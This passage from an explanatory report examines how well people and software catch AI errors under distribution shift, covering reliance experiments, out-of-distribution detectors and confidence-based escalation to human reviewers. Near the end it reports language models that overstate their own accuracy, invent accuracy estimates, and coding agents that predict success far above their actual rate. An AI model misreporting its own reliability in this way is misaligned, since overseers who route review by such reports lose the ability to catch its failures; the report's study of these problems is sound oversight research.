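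The tool failed and people partly made up for it, which is close to what defenders of human oversight have in mind. Unlike many overseers, the workers could draw on the call itself and on administrative records as well as the score. The study also compared their decisions with the score the software should have shown, not with what later happened to the child. It therefore supports the claim that people can spot a faulty output, but not that they judge risk better than a working tool.

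### How experts notice that something does not fit

Klein's research gives the best reason to think that expertise can help in unfamiliar conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. By going through specific incidents with them, researchers identified a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a rule based on adult patients would have been misleading.

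Experts can also recognise that a case fits no pattern they know. Some physicians notice that a patient's symptoms don't match any familiar illness and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability as a mark of real expertise, and they distinguish it from confidence in one's own answers. People can learn to detect anomalies in the world around them, but they are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are right. An experienced operator may therefore be better at judging when to stop and ask for help than at identifying something unfamiliar.

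People can also reason about causes when they have no similar past case to draw on. The fire commanders whom Klein studied usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out in the building they faced, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Similarly, an operator might work out that a running engine would melt the snow on a tank's rear deck, without ever having seen this happen. This approach depends on how well the person understands the causes. A commander who does not know that the heat shielding is damaged will misjudge how the fire will behave.

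Anomaly detection works best when strange cases are rare. On the first day of snow every image looks unusual, so an operator's feeling that something is wrong doesn't help them tell the model's wrong labels from its right ones. That feeling could still be a good reason to stop using the system until someone has checked it.

Kahneman and Klein agree that people should supervise algorithms and watch for changes in the environment that would make the algorithms obsolete. They add that this is difficult because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Klein's "premortem" is one way to use people's causal knowledge before they become passive. A team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member takes two minutes to write down possible reasons. A team about to deploy a vehicle recogniser could imagine that it had failed during a winter campaign.

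### Why people miss what is in front of them

Even an expert with a clear view can overlook something strange. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla into one set of scans, and most of the radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that many had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to see something visible because attention is on another task. An operator checking whether the vehicle in a box is a tank could similarly miss a group of children beside it.

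People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed a much larger share of the tools when few images contained one. This is a problem for overseers of accurate models, because those models make few errors.

Psychologists explain much of this effect by a shift in how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target. A simple model shows how large the shift could be. Suppose that each output gives the overseer an impression of wrongness. Impressions of correct outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and impressions of wrong outputs follow the same curve centred on 2. The overseer challenges every output whose impression exceeds some threshold. If all mistakes are equally bad and the model's error rate is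 *e*, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

1 + ½ ln((1 − *e*)/*e*).

| Model's error rate | Best threshold | Errors missed | Correct outputs challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 30% | 1.42 | 28% | 8% |
| 5% | 2.47 | 68% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

The overseer is equally good at telling errors from correct outputs in every row. At an error rate of 1%, an overseer trying to make as few mistakes as possible should let 90% of the errors through, because a lower threshold would mean challenging too many correct outputs. Real people may not shift their threshold this far, and they shouldn't if a missed error is much worse than a needless challenge.

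In the model, an overseer used to a 1% error rate in summer has a threshold of 3.30. If the rate rises to 30% in snow without the overseer realising, they will still miss 90% of the errors. An overseer who knows about the change and adjusts will miss only 28%. Telling overseers that conditions have changed can therefore matter as much as choosing perceptive people. Planted test cases may also help to keep their thresholds low.

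### What Petrov's decision can show

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983, had to judge whether an extremely rare event, a nuclear attack, was under way. Keating links the idea that people should make such decisions to a 2024 joint statement in which the United States and China agreed that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons.

Petrov described his reasoning in interviews years later. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then a few more. He expected a real American first strike to involve a huge number of missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar operators had also seen no missiles. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

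His judgement doesn't meet the conditions for skilled intuition, because nobody had ever practised recognising a real nuclear attack. He relied instead on reasoning about what an attacker would do, knowledge of the system's weaknesses, and a separate source of evidence. A person can bring such things to an unfamiliar case, and the warning system did not take them into account.

Luck also played a part. Petrov admitted he was never certain, and he believed a colleague on the same shift would probably have passed the alarm on. His main reason for doubting the alarm was the small number of missiles. If the same fault had produced hundreds of false launches, the number would have suggested a real attack.

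One success is very weak evidence of how often officers like Petrov would succeed. If such officers correctly dismissed only one false alarm in twenty, a single trial would still have a 5% chance of ending as his did. People also tell his story because he was right, so his case wasn't randomly chosen from warning officers' decisions.

The case is even less informative about the opposite mistake, dismissing a warning of a real attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have made the same decision that night and been right. In the terms used for the vehicle recogniser, Petrov's decision is one observation of the correction rate and none of the false override rate. Estimating the false override rate would require knowing how often officers dismiss warnings of real attacks, and no such attack has taken place.

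## Measuring whether people reject a model's errors on unfamiliar cases

To estimate how often overseers correct a machine's errors or override its correct outputs, researchers need many decisions, not just one like Petrov's. The cases should have known answers, and only some should resemble the model's training data. Experiments that include both familiar and unfamiliar cases are rare. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) cites only two, and their findings about what people do conflict.

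Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong outputs. The general tendency behind it, automation bias, takes two forms: a person may follow a wrong output, or may overlook something because the system did not point it out. Following a wrong output is easier to measure. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people with all levels of technical knowledge followed a model's incorrect recommendations, even on questions they would have got right alone.

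### How the direct test worked

Most experiments on this subject split one dataset at random, train a model on one part, and test both people and the model on the other. The test cases therefore resemble the training data, so the model performs at its best and people have little to add. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that this could explain why people with AI help so seldom beat the AI alone. They expected people to do better relative to the model on out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the training data.

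The study used three tasks. In the first, participants saw seven facts about a defendant, such as age, prior arrests and type of offence, and predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The records came from the US Department of Justice. In the second, participants predicted whether a defendant in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and decided whether it described a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

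To create a distribution shift, the researchers kept one group of cases out of the training data. The pretrial model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, then tested on younger ones. For COMPAS, the cutoff was 26. The biography model was trained on texts of at least 281 characters, then tested on shorter ones. The researchers chose these cutoffs to make the model's accuracy fall as much as possible.

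Each task had 1,296 crowdworkers, divided into six groups of 216. Every participant judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. One group had no help. The other five began with a few practice cases that showed the model's predictions and the reasons for them. Some groups saw static explanations, with the influential facts or words highlighted, while others saw interactive ones, so a participant could raise a defendant's age, for example, and watch the prediction change. During the test, three of these five groups saw the model's prediction for each case.

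### What happened to accuracy

The table compares the group without help to the model on the same cases.

| Task | People alone, in-distribution | People alone, OOD | Model alone, in-distribution | Model alone, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

In the two crime-prediction tasks, people got worse along with the model, but the model fell further, until both were close to the 50% expected from guessing. This resembles the last row of the vehicle recogniser's table, where snow also impaired the overseer. Only the biographies show what defenders of human oversight expect. The model lost 7.5 points and people gained 4.9, though the model was still 8 points ahead.

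On in-distribution cases, all six groups did worse than the model alone on every task. On out-of-distribution cases, the gap narrowed in almost every group. Four of the six groups scored slightly above the model in the pretrial task, and one did in COMPAS, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In the biography task, every group still did significantly worse than the model. Only two of the five groups that scored above the model could see its predictions while deciding, so the other three results are not evidence about oversight.

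The pretrial result is weaker than it looks. The model was wrong 45% of the time on young defendants, so overseers would break even if they corrected wrong outputs at only 1.2 times the rate at which they spoiled correct ones. No group did measurably better than that. If a model is barely more accurate than a coin toss, switching it off makes more sense than supervising it.

### Whether people recognised the errors

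The performance gap between participants and the model can narrow simply because the model gets worse. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted how often participants agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong.

In the pretrial task, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions about older defendants at least as often as with its correct ones. Under the earlier formula for overseers who cannot tell which outputs are wrong, a person who disagrees with the model on one case in five is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the model when its error rate is 31.6%. People working alone were 7.5 points less accurate than the model.

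On younger defendants, all six groups agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions. Some groups also did so on the COMPAS data, but in the biography task only the group without help changed significantly. Liu and colleagues suggest people may be better at spotting the model's mistakes on out-of-distribution cases.

The detailed results give only limited support for this. The drop also appeared among people who had never seen the model's predictions and so could not have been rejecting them. Their own guesses about young defendants matched the model's less often. Five of the six pretrial groups also agreed with fewer of the model's *correct* predictions, so the correction rate and the false override rate rose together. Among the three groups that saw the predictions, only one was significantly more likely to accept correct predictions than wrong ones on out-of-distribution cases in both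 crime-prediction tasks.

Showing people the model's prediction also made them more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. On short biographies, the three groups that saw predictions agreed with significantly more wrong ones than the three groups that did not see them. The pretrial task showed a similar pattern. This is overreliance, although showing predictions still improved accuracy in the biography task because the model was usually right.

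Interactive explanations did not help people reject errors. In the crime-prediction tasks, participants were more likely to say the model's help was useful when they could experiment with it, but they were no more accurate. A pilot study in which 15 people thought aloud as they worked suggests that explanations may be a poor guide because people tended to override the model when its reasons clashed with their intuitions. One participant could not see why the model linked violent offences with *keeping* the terms of release. The researchers point out that the link may be real, since people who face serious charges have more reason to behave.

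The experiment is a clearly limited test of the general claim. Its models were linear, adding up a weight for each fact or word, and were far simpler than current systems. The shifts were mild, since a 24-year-old defendant is not very different from a 26-year-old. The participants were crowdworkers who spent about nine minutes in total. Their lack of professional experience matters less for crime prediction, because most of the professional judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied also did worse than an algorithm. A study of nurses and 2026 experiments on people checking advanced language models provide more direct evidence about professional skill and modern AI.

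### Why people sometimes rely more on a failing model

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift. According to Lai and colleagues, people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, even though it was less accurate there.

The biography task offers a possible explanation. People agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies than on long ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the model when the text was too short for them to feel sure. An unfamiliar case gives people reason to doubt both the model and themselves, and which doubt is stronger probably depends on the cues they have.

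One sign that a case is unfamiliar to a model is that it looks odd. A tank in a snowdrift looks odd, but a 22-year-old defendant doesn't, unless the overseer knows that the model learned only from older people. Even people who can see the relevant numbers may not use them well. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to adjust an algorithm's predictions on a mixture of ordinary cases and cases unlike its training data. The unusual cases needed larger adjustments, but people adjusted the two kinds by amounts that were too similar. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind of case.

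Errors can be harder to correct when unusual cases are mixed with ordinary ones. Suppose an algorithm needs no correction on ordinary cases and a correction of 10 on unusual ones. Someone who adds 5 every time is always wrong by 5, but someone who sees only unusual cases can settle on adding 10. An operator who uses the vehicle recogniser during a thaw, with snow on some fields and bare earth on others, may therefore have a harder job than one who works in deep winter.

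People adjusted sensibly when they were told whether a case was unusual or ordinary. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, a warning on unusual cases brought participants 35% closer to the best prediction, an endorsement of ordinary cases brought them 28% closer, and the two together brought them 49% closer.

Stated confidence is another cue. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park et al., 2021) measured how unlike the training data each input was and converted this into a confidence score. Participants who made medical decisions with this score trusted the high-scoring results and disregarded the others. This score is more promising than the model's own confidence, which is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, but people who follow a score will also follow it when it is wrong.

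Feedback is the cue overseers in the field are most likely to lack. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who learn little about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. This works badly when the person and the model share a weakness. If an operator and the recogniser both mistake snow-covered trucks for tanks, the operator may trust the recogniser more after each shared mistake.

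Chiang and Yin found that people relied more on a failing model, perhaps because they saw nothing odd, got no feedback and had no warning. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Whether practice at finding errors helps

One possible remedy is to show people that the model makes mistakes. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried this with 234 participants who judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests. Participants answered first, then saw the model's answer with the ten most influential words highlighted, and could change their own answer. The model was right on 80% of the reviews.

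Three of the four groups also practised "debugging" the model on eight reviews. They judged whether its answer was correct, adjusted the highlighting where it seemed misleading, and then found out what they had missed. By design, the model was wrong on half of these reviews, to make participants more critical.

Participants relied on the model less but did not get better at telling its good advice from its bad advice, and those who saw its weaknesses early underestimated its accuracy. The test reviews came from the same dataset as the model's training examples, so the experiment does not show how the practice would work on out-of-distribution cases. The result matches what the earlier threshold model predicts for an overseer who only lowers the threshold for challenging outputs. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the extra challenges help only if people correct wrong outputs at more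 than four times the rate at which they spoil correct ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice based on more than one type of input. The plainest gave only the overall advice, and the fullest added separate advice for each type of input, with explanations. The share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Almost all of the gain came from people following correct advice more often. People did not override wrong advice detectably more often, and an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to fix one.

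*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance more strictly, as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Neither debugging practice nor the fuller display improved that ability. A display that makes people more likely to accept a model's advice is useful while the model is mostly right, but it could do harm when conditions change, for example if an army introduces it in summer and still uses it in snow.

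### Whether experts correct an AI as they would correct a colleague

Experts may be more willing than crowdworkers to challenge a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* More than 1,300 Greek teachers saw the same student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. They also varied whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

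Teachers corrected overly lenient grades to a similar degree whether the grades were labelled as human or AI, but they corrected overly harsh grades less under the AI label. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the AI label widened the "grading fairness gap", the distance between teachers' revised marks and a benchmark, by 22%. Silicon Canals, which checked the paper's text against its table, gives average gaps of 1.384 under the human label and 1.584 under the AI label. Those averages differ by only 14%, so the 22% seems to come from the paper's separate estimate of the label's effect, 0.300.

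Megalokonomou thinks people take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI. If that is right, automation bias depends partly on whether the AI errs by being too strict or too lenient. An operator might be slower to question a recognition system that reports too many threats than one that reports too few, though grading essays is very different from identifying tanks.

The teachers least likely to challenge the harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. An organisation that chose overseers for their qualifications and technical confidence could therefore select some of the people least likely to challenge an AI. The experiment shows that experts can apply a different standard to the same mistake because of its source. However, the researchers planted the errors, so it does not show how teachers would handle essays unlike those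 an AI had learned from.

### Recognising a shift from its surroundings

Besides judging individual outputs, doctors and nurses can notice that something about their hospital has changed, which may be easier than recognising a wrong prediction about a patient. In the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give a checklist of such changes. They advise hospitals to set up a committee to oversee AI systems, and they ask frontline staff to report possible shifts to it.

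Hospital staff can easily notice some of these changes. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, were positive almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests can be positive for many other reasons. A clinician who knows that the laboratory has changed its test can suspect any model that still interprets the result in the old way. One commercial system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, was up to 40% worse at recognising harmless moles when a surgeon had marked the skin with a pen. Staff can see the pen mark, but they would have to know that it can affect the system's accuracy.

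Some changes in conditions are not visible to staff. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory results and vital signs, and its performance dropped suddenly after the hospital changed its record-keeping software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Staff could not have seen this by looking at the patient, and would have had to connect the software change with a prediction that no longer made sense.

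Finlayson and colleagues also ask clinicians to report models that begin to predict too much or too little risk for a group of patients. To do this, clinicians must follow many cases and learn how they turned out, but overseers often lack that feedback. One model for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis scored 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one, on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 is chance. Individual predictions at the second hospital need not have looked strange. The checklist gives well-founded advice with examples from real failures, but it does not measure how often clinicians notice such changes.

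The software can also affect how well clinicians perform. The checklist includes computer-aided detection for mammograms, which seemed to help radiologists in early studies. Some later analyses found that radiologists performed worse with it, and Finlayson and colleagues treat this as automation bias. If a hospital relies on radiologists to report problems with such a system, their own detection may already have declined.

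Overseers can also decide in advance where to trust a model. Lai and colleagues tested this with 240 crowdworkers and models that flagged toxic online comments. Participants looked at a model's predictions and chose keywords for which it seemed reliable, and the system then acted only on comments containing those keywords. This raised the share of flagged comments that were toxic, both for a model trained on data from the same community and for one trained on different data. But even with this restriction, the model trained on different data did worse than simple keyword rules that used no AI.

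The same researchers had tried a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where it reported comments that it classed as toxic. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because too many of the reports were wrong. The moderators could easily notice the mistakes because the reported comments arrived in their queue and they could judge each one by reading it. If the model had missed toxic comments, it would not have sent those comments to the moderators for review.

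## Using software to call for human review

An army that processes thousands of images a day can't have people study them all closely. Something has to choose which ones they see, as the model did for the Reddit moderators. One option is an OOD detector, software that scores how much each input differs from the training data and calls for human review when the score passes a threshold. Developers can add many kinds of detector to a finished model without retraining it.

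### How a detector scores an input

An image classifier first turns a picture into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. From these it calculates a raw score, or logit, for each category it knows. If *z*ᵢ is the logit for category *i*, the classifier turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The simplest detector uses the highest class probability. Its score is 1 − max *p*ᵢ, so an input counts as unfamiliar when no category stands out. The method's weakness is that networks can be very confident about nonsense, such as Dujmović and colleagues' abstract patterns.

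Part of the trouble is that the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the vehicle recogniser gives a tank in a summer field a logit of 8 for "enemy tank" and 4 for "other", and gives a shape in a snowdrift 3 and −1. The gap is 4 both times, so the recogniser reports 98.2% for both, although its evidence for either category is much weaker in the snow. The energy score keeps this information:

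*E*(*x*) = −log Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ)

The energy is −8.02 for the summer tank and −3.02 for the snowdrift. Higher energy means a less familiar input.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the internal representation instead of the logits. The developer runs the training examples through the model and calculates the average representation *μ*꜀ for each category *c*, along with a matrix Σ that describes how widely the examples scatter around those averages in each direction. A new input with representation *h* gets the score

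*M*(*x*) = min꜀ (*h* − *μ*꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*꜀),

which is its squared distance from the nearest category, measured relative to the normal scatter. Suppose the training tanks vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, independently. A new image that lies 5 units from the average scores 0.25 in the first direction but 25 in the second. The method assumes that each category's examples form a bell-shaped cloud, which may not be true.

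### How well detectors work

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Organisations can't work out how many alerts to expect from an AUROC. To estimate this, researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it also flags, called the false alarm rate at 95% detection. Some papers reverse the definition. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) uses nearly the same name for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Organisations need the first version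 to plan reviewers' workloads.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 detection methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Their largest test used a network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K, and the unfamiliar pictures showed things outside those categories. They used the term near-OOD for collections of unfamiliar pictures that were harder to detect and far-OOD for those that were easier. The table gives their AUROC results, along with false alarm rates from *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The last row shows ASH, one of the strongest methods, which adjusts the network's internal values before scoring them.

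| Method | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | False alarms at 95% detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 57.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 71.9% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 50.5% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 37.0% |

Park and colleagues' own methods also had false alarm rates of at least about 37% on this test. Near-OOD cases are still hard for newer detectors. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on pictures and text, reached an AUROC of 96.7% on a far-OOD dataset of textures but 84.2% on a near-OOD dataset.

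The Mahalanobis distance did very poorly in the table but much better with a different kind of network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (2026), it reached 91.3% with a vision transformer, compared with 93.0% for energy and 87.4% for the highest class probability. Zhang and colleagues also found that no method was best on all their datasets, so an army could not choose a detector for its recogniser from a published ranking.

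These tests may also reveal little about how detectors handle snow. Zhang and colleagues count an input as OOD only if its true category is missing from the model's list. They treat a blurry picture of a dog as familiar because the model should still recognise the dog. By that rule, a white-painted tank in a snowdrift is familiar too. When they added blurred pictures and pictures in unusual styles to the familiar set, every approach did significantly worse. A detector that is good at spotting new kinds of object can therefore raise many alarms when only the weather has changed.

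### How many alerts a reviewer gets

Suppose a system processes 10,000 inputs, and 100 of them (1%) are out-of-distribution (OOD). The detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 20% of the other 9,900.

| | OOD inputs | Familiar inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the reviewer | 95 | 1,980 | 2,075 |
| Passed without review | 5 | 7,920 | 7,925 |

Only 4.6% of the alerts are real, because familiar inputs, which can trigger false alarms, outnumber out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs 99 to 1. At 30 seconds per alert, the reviewer needs more than 17 hours to find 95 OOD inputs, and the software misses another five.

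No detector in the ImageNet-1K table has a false alarm rate as low as 20%. At a rate of 37%, the reviewer would get about 3,750 alerts. A detector that uses the highest class probability has a rate of 57%, so it would produce more than 5,700 alerts and send more than half of all inputs for review.

The organisation can reduce alerts by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more OOD inputs. We can estimate how quickly misses increase by assuming that the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the example. The AUROC is then about 96%.

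| OOD inputs caught | False alarm rate | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real | OOD inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 43.6% | 4,419 | 2.2% | 1 |
| 95% | 20.0% | 2,075 | 4.6% | 5 |
| 90% | 11.4% | 1,220 | 7.4% | 10 |
| 80% | 5.0% | 575 | 13.9% | 20 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 114 | 44% | 50 |

Catching the last few cases is expensive. Going from 95% to 99% detection finds four more OOD inputs and adds 2,344 alerts.

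The reviewer may also respond badly to so many false alarms. Under the earlier threshold model, if 4.6% of alerts are real, an overseer who tries to minimize mistakes will dismiss about 70% of the real ones, much as the Therac-25 operators dismissed real warnings. Reviewers will dismiss fewer alerts if they keep in mind that missing an OOD case can be much worse than wasting half a minute.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

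Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some errors and flag some correct answers, because models are often right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. The network in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K test got 24% of ordinary test pictures wrong, even with no shift in the data.

Software that sends only unfamiliar cases to human reviewers can miss most of a model's errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a classifier was wrong about 23.4% of the short, unfamiliar biographies and 15.9% of the long, familiar ones. If 100 out of 10,000 biographies were short and a detector flagged exactly those 100, the reviewer would see about 23 wrong answers, and about 1,574 others would pass without review.

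A detector can still improve oversight if the outputs it flags are wrong more often than the rest. Take the vehicle recogniser again, which is wrong on 5% of images in summer and 30% in snow. The same overseer corrects 40% of wrong outputs and mistakenly overrides 3% of correct ones, so their review increases the number of correct outputs only when the error rate is above 7%. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images show snow and the rest show summer, and that summer images flagged by mistake are no more likely to be misclassified than other summer images. The net effect on the number of correct outputs then depends on which outputs the overseer reviews.

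| What the overseer reviews | Wrong outputs reviewed | Error rate among reviewed outputs | Net change in correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 images | 525 | 5.3% | −74 |
| 2,075 alerts (95% detection) | about 128 | 6.1% | −7 |
| 575 alerts (80% detection) | about 49 | 8.5% | +4 |

The detector makes oversight less harmful even at the lower threshold, because the overseer has fewer summer images on which to introduce errors. Oversight helps only at the higher threshold, even though the detector then misses four times as many snow images. The benefit is tiny, and the overseer sees fewer than one in ten of the recogniser's wrong outputs. An organisation that wants to catch errors should therefore test how often flagged outputs are wrong, as well as how often they are out-of-distribution (OOD).

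### Shifts that detectors cannot learn to recognise

Software can't detect some errors from the input alone. An enemy tank that an ally has captured looks just like one the enemy still holds, so a detector that sees only the images must flag both for human review or neither.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a general limit on detecting unfamiliar inputs. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap without restriction, no algorithm trained only on familiar examples can get as close as we like to the best possible detector for every set of unfamiliar inputs that might turn up, however much data it has.

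Removing the overlap does not always solve the problem. For detectors built from fully connected networks, a standard design, Fang and colleagues prove that learning is possible without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reports further negative results under a weaker definition of learning. It also extends the "no free lunch" theorem to OOD detection. That theorem states that no single learning method works for every problem.

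Intuitively, training data contain examples of familiar inputs but no information about what else may arrive. The developer has to make an assumption about that, and an assumption that suits one kind of unfamiliar input can fail on another. Detectors can still be useful despite these theorems. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, which is consistent with the better results on far-OOD images. But they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

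How well a detector spots an unfamiliar feature can depend on what the feature looks like. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a detector that compares each input with its nearest neighbours in the training data had an AUROC of 83.7% when ink marks resembled the part of the image that the model relies on, but 62.1% when they did not. If the same pattern holds for a vehicle recogniser, the detector may do worst on strange features that look nothing like a tank, and a developer who had tested it only on tank-coloured marks would overestimate how well it works.

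A detector that examines one input at a time also can't pick up a change in the mix of inputs, like the one on the winter supply road. Statistical monitoring of the whole stream of images can catch some of these changes. People can also check a small random sample of recent outputs. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses such samples to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. This method requires someone who can find out the right answers, but not software that detects the shift.

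### Language models that report their own confidence

A language model, which generates text piece by piece, can also state how confident it is in an answer. An organisation can then let the system act on confident answers and send the rest to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold. If the model is right with probability *p*, acting on its answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. Calling a person has a fixed cost. Calling is therefore cheaper when

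*p* < 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error).

If an error costs four times as much as a review, a person should review every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. If an error costs 100 times as much, the threshold is 99%. These thresholds assume that the stated probabilities are accurate and that the reviewer always gets the answer right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case at hand, then asked whether to act on its answer or call a person. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly calling a person to mostly acting when the stated accuracy reached about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, switched at 91%. Two organisations that give the same instructions to different models could therefore get very different amounts of human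 review. Without the accuracy information, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

After further training, one of the models made the right choice almost every time, including on a task it had not trained on. But it relied on the accuracy figure in the prompt. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made up accuracy estimates and was right about 84% of the time. In unfamiliar conditions, nobody has a reliable accuracy figure to give the model.

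A model's stated confidence can match its average accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every answer, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports something close to this in a small model with 2 billion parameters, tested mainly on questions whose answers appear in a given passage. The model's stated confidence was among the best calibrated of the measures compared, but it was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model used only eight different confidence values across 10,705 answers, and a 50% threshold would have let through nearly all of them, including the wrong ones.

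Alves and Vermeersch did better by training a simple classifier on the model's internal representation to predict whether an answer was correct. With the same threshold of 50%, 95% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 76% of the right answers. About 81% of the model's answers were right, so the classifier would send roughly 35% of all answers to a person, and about 3% of all answers would be wrong but accepted. However, its advantage shrank on datasets it had not trained on, so the classifier itself is vulnerable to distribution shift. Results from such a small model may also not apply to larger ones.

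Confidence reports seem least useful for long tasks. A small test in 2026 examined 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both already surpassed by newer models. Stated confidence helped identify wrong answers on structured question-answering tasks, but was of little value on a benchmark of software repairs. The test covered only two models and four benchmarks, so the difference between types of task is more dependable than the exact figures. It was also not designed to compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) supports the finding about software. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, estimated a 73% chance of success after finishing 100 programming tasks, but only 35% of the attempts succeeded. If an organisation called a person only when the estimate was below 50%, most of the failures could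 pass without review.

### When many cases become unfamiliar at once

Unfamiliar cases can arrive together, as when snow affects every image from a region on the same day, but the arithmetic so far assumes that they arrive independently. Under that assumption, the number of alerts from 10,000 inputs would usually stay within about 80 of 2,075, and the organisation could hire reviewers to match. If snow instead makes 30% of the inputs OOD, the detector sends 2,850 real alerts and 1,400 false ones. Two thirds of the alerts are then real, which makes it much easier for reviewers to stay attentive, but the total is 4,250, about twice as many as before.

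Queues of review requests can grow quickly when an AI meets unfamiliar conditions. Suppose 20 people each answer one request per minute, and requests normally arrive at 10 per minute. If an event raises the rate to 30 per minute, the backlog grows by 10 requests every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes half an hour to reach a person.

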